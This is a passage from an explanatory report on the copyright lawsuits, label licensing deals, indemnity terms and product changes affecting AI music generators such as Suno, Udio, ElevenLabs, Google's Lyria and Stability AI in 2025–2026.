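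Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*, finds the examples of copied output compelling but thinks courts still need to examine the claims about training data, intent and scale. Both cases were only at the complaint stage in November.

Kobalt's agreement with ElevenLabs addresses the same risk. An email to Kobalt's songwriters promised "No identifiable soundalikes" and no outputs containing lyrics, song titles or the names of artists. ElevenLabs also screens uploads for copyrighted material. These measures reduce the risk, but ElevenLabs has not published a test like GEMA's, so it is unknown how often Music v2 or v2.5 reproduces a melody from its training data.

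### Whether customers have protection

ElevenLabs' documentation describes Eleven Music as cleared for nearly all commercial uses but doesn't mention an indemnity, which is a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages. If an advertising agency used a generated jingle and a songwriter sued, claiming to recognise the tune, the clearance would mean that ElevenLabs permitted the advertisement, but it wouldn't commit the company to paying for the agency's defence.

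Suno assigns paying subscribers any rights it has in their songs but doesn't guarantee that any copyright exists. Under its terms, "applicable rights holders" may be entitled to revenue from songs released on other platforms, so a subscriber could have to share that income.

The lawsuits above target AI companies, not their users, so an ordinary songwriter seems to face little immediate risk. A large advertiser has more to lose and should get a written indemnity before using music from any of these services.

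### Udio, Google and Stability AI

Udio has agreements with two of the three major labels, compared with one for ElevenLabs. It settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner soon afterwards, but Sony has not licensed it. Udio later added agreements with Merlin, Kobalt, Believe and the National Music Publishers' Association, as Music Business Worldwide reported in August.

Sony's case against Udio resembles the one against Suno. After gaining access to Udio's training data, Sony tried to add about 30,000 recordings to its original complaint. The judge refused, so Sony filed a second lawsuit on 20 July 2026, over 30,117 recordings. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) puts the possible damages at more than $4.5 billion. Udio's other agreements can't settle claims to recordings Sony owns.

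Google's position on training is less clear. *AI Copyright and Trade Secret Litigation Heats Up*, a brief summary from the website US IP Law Tracker, reports that Google wants a court to dismiss a lawsuit by artists, arguing that uploading to YouTube counts as consent to AI training. This report is secondhand, and Google's argument doesn't show which recordings it used for Lyria. If the argument succeeds, Google would have access to an enormous collection that its smaller rivals could not legally copy in the same way. It might still face claims from people whose music someone else uploaded.

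Stability AI presents licensed training data as a selling point. Sacra's *Udio Licensed Training Data Strategy* contrasts this with Suno's early emphasis on speed and ease of use. Sacra argues that licensed audio helps Stability AI win business customers whose lawyers want indemnities and records of the data's origin. Stability AI has since formed alliances with Universal and Warner, but these don't by themselves show what it used to train version 3.0.

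### How the agreements changed the products

The clearest effect is that Suno's users lost access to v5 and v5.5. Retiring a model stops it from generating more songs, but doesn't remove the songs it already made or anything v6 may have learned from them.

Universal has treated Udio and Suno differently, mainly over downloads. It favours a "walled garden", in which fans can remix music but can't take the results elsewhere. Udio accepted this and blocked downloads. Suno wants to offer such remixes alongside its ordinary generator, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". Suno has limited downloads but not ended them, which was enough for Warner. Complete Music Update suggests that the disagreement over downloads is why Universal is still suing Suno.

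Rights holders also want to track songs after they leave a service. Two methods are a hidden watermark, like Google's SynthID, and a fingerprint, which is a compact description of a recording that lets software recognise it elsewhere. Kobalt's agreement with ElevenLabs provides for both, and Suno committed to both before launching v6.

"Artist opt-in" can refer to two different choices. The first is whether a company may train on an artist's work. Kobalt's songwriters have this choice with ElevenLabs, and Believe's artists have a similar one with Suno. Brody said that Warner decided what music to provide, so it is unclear whether its individual artists had a say. The second choice is whether fans may remix an artist's songs or use the artist's voice. Suno's planned artist experiences and ElevenLabs' platform with Universal both depend on this second choice. An artist who declines to join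 a remix service may therefore still have music in a training set.

Suno now shares part of its revenue with its partners, who decide how to distribute it. Neither Suno nor Warner has disclosed how much an artist receives.

### Whether licensing gave Music v2 an advantage

In May 2026, ElevenLabs had a stronger claim than Suno to have trained its model with permission. It said it had used only licensed data, while Suno had admitted in court that its data probably included the labels' recordings. Suno had settled with Warner, but its customers were still using v5.5, which predated the licensed models. Udio had agreements with two major labels but didn't allow downloads, and Stable Audio didn't generate vocals. For a business that wanted downloadable songs with singing, ElevenLabs was the most reassuring choice.

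ElevenLabs' advantage was narrower than "cleared for commercial use" suggested. Its claim was unverified, it had not published a test for copied melodies or an indemnity for ordinary customers, and it had no major label among its partners. The main practical benefit was probably that a developer who chose Music v2 in May could still use it in December, whereas Suno had withdrawn the models it offered that spring.

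Suno's v6 removed much of the difference in licensing between Suno and ElevenLabs. Suno can now also cite licensed training music, including recordings from a major label, though neither company lets outsiders inspect its training data. For someone making a birthday song, licensing is no longer a strong reason to prefer ElevenLabs.

Universal and Sony are challenging Suno's v6 itself, and Suno faces potential damages larger than its valuation. If a court accepts the argument about distillation, Suno could have to withdraw v6 or retrain it without the disputed material, which is a risk for a company planning to use the same generator for years.
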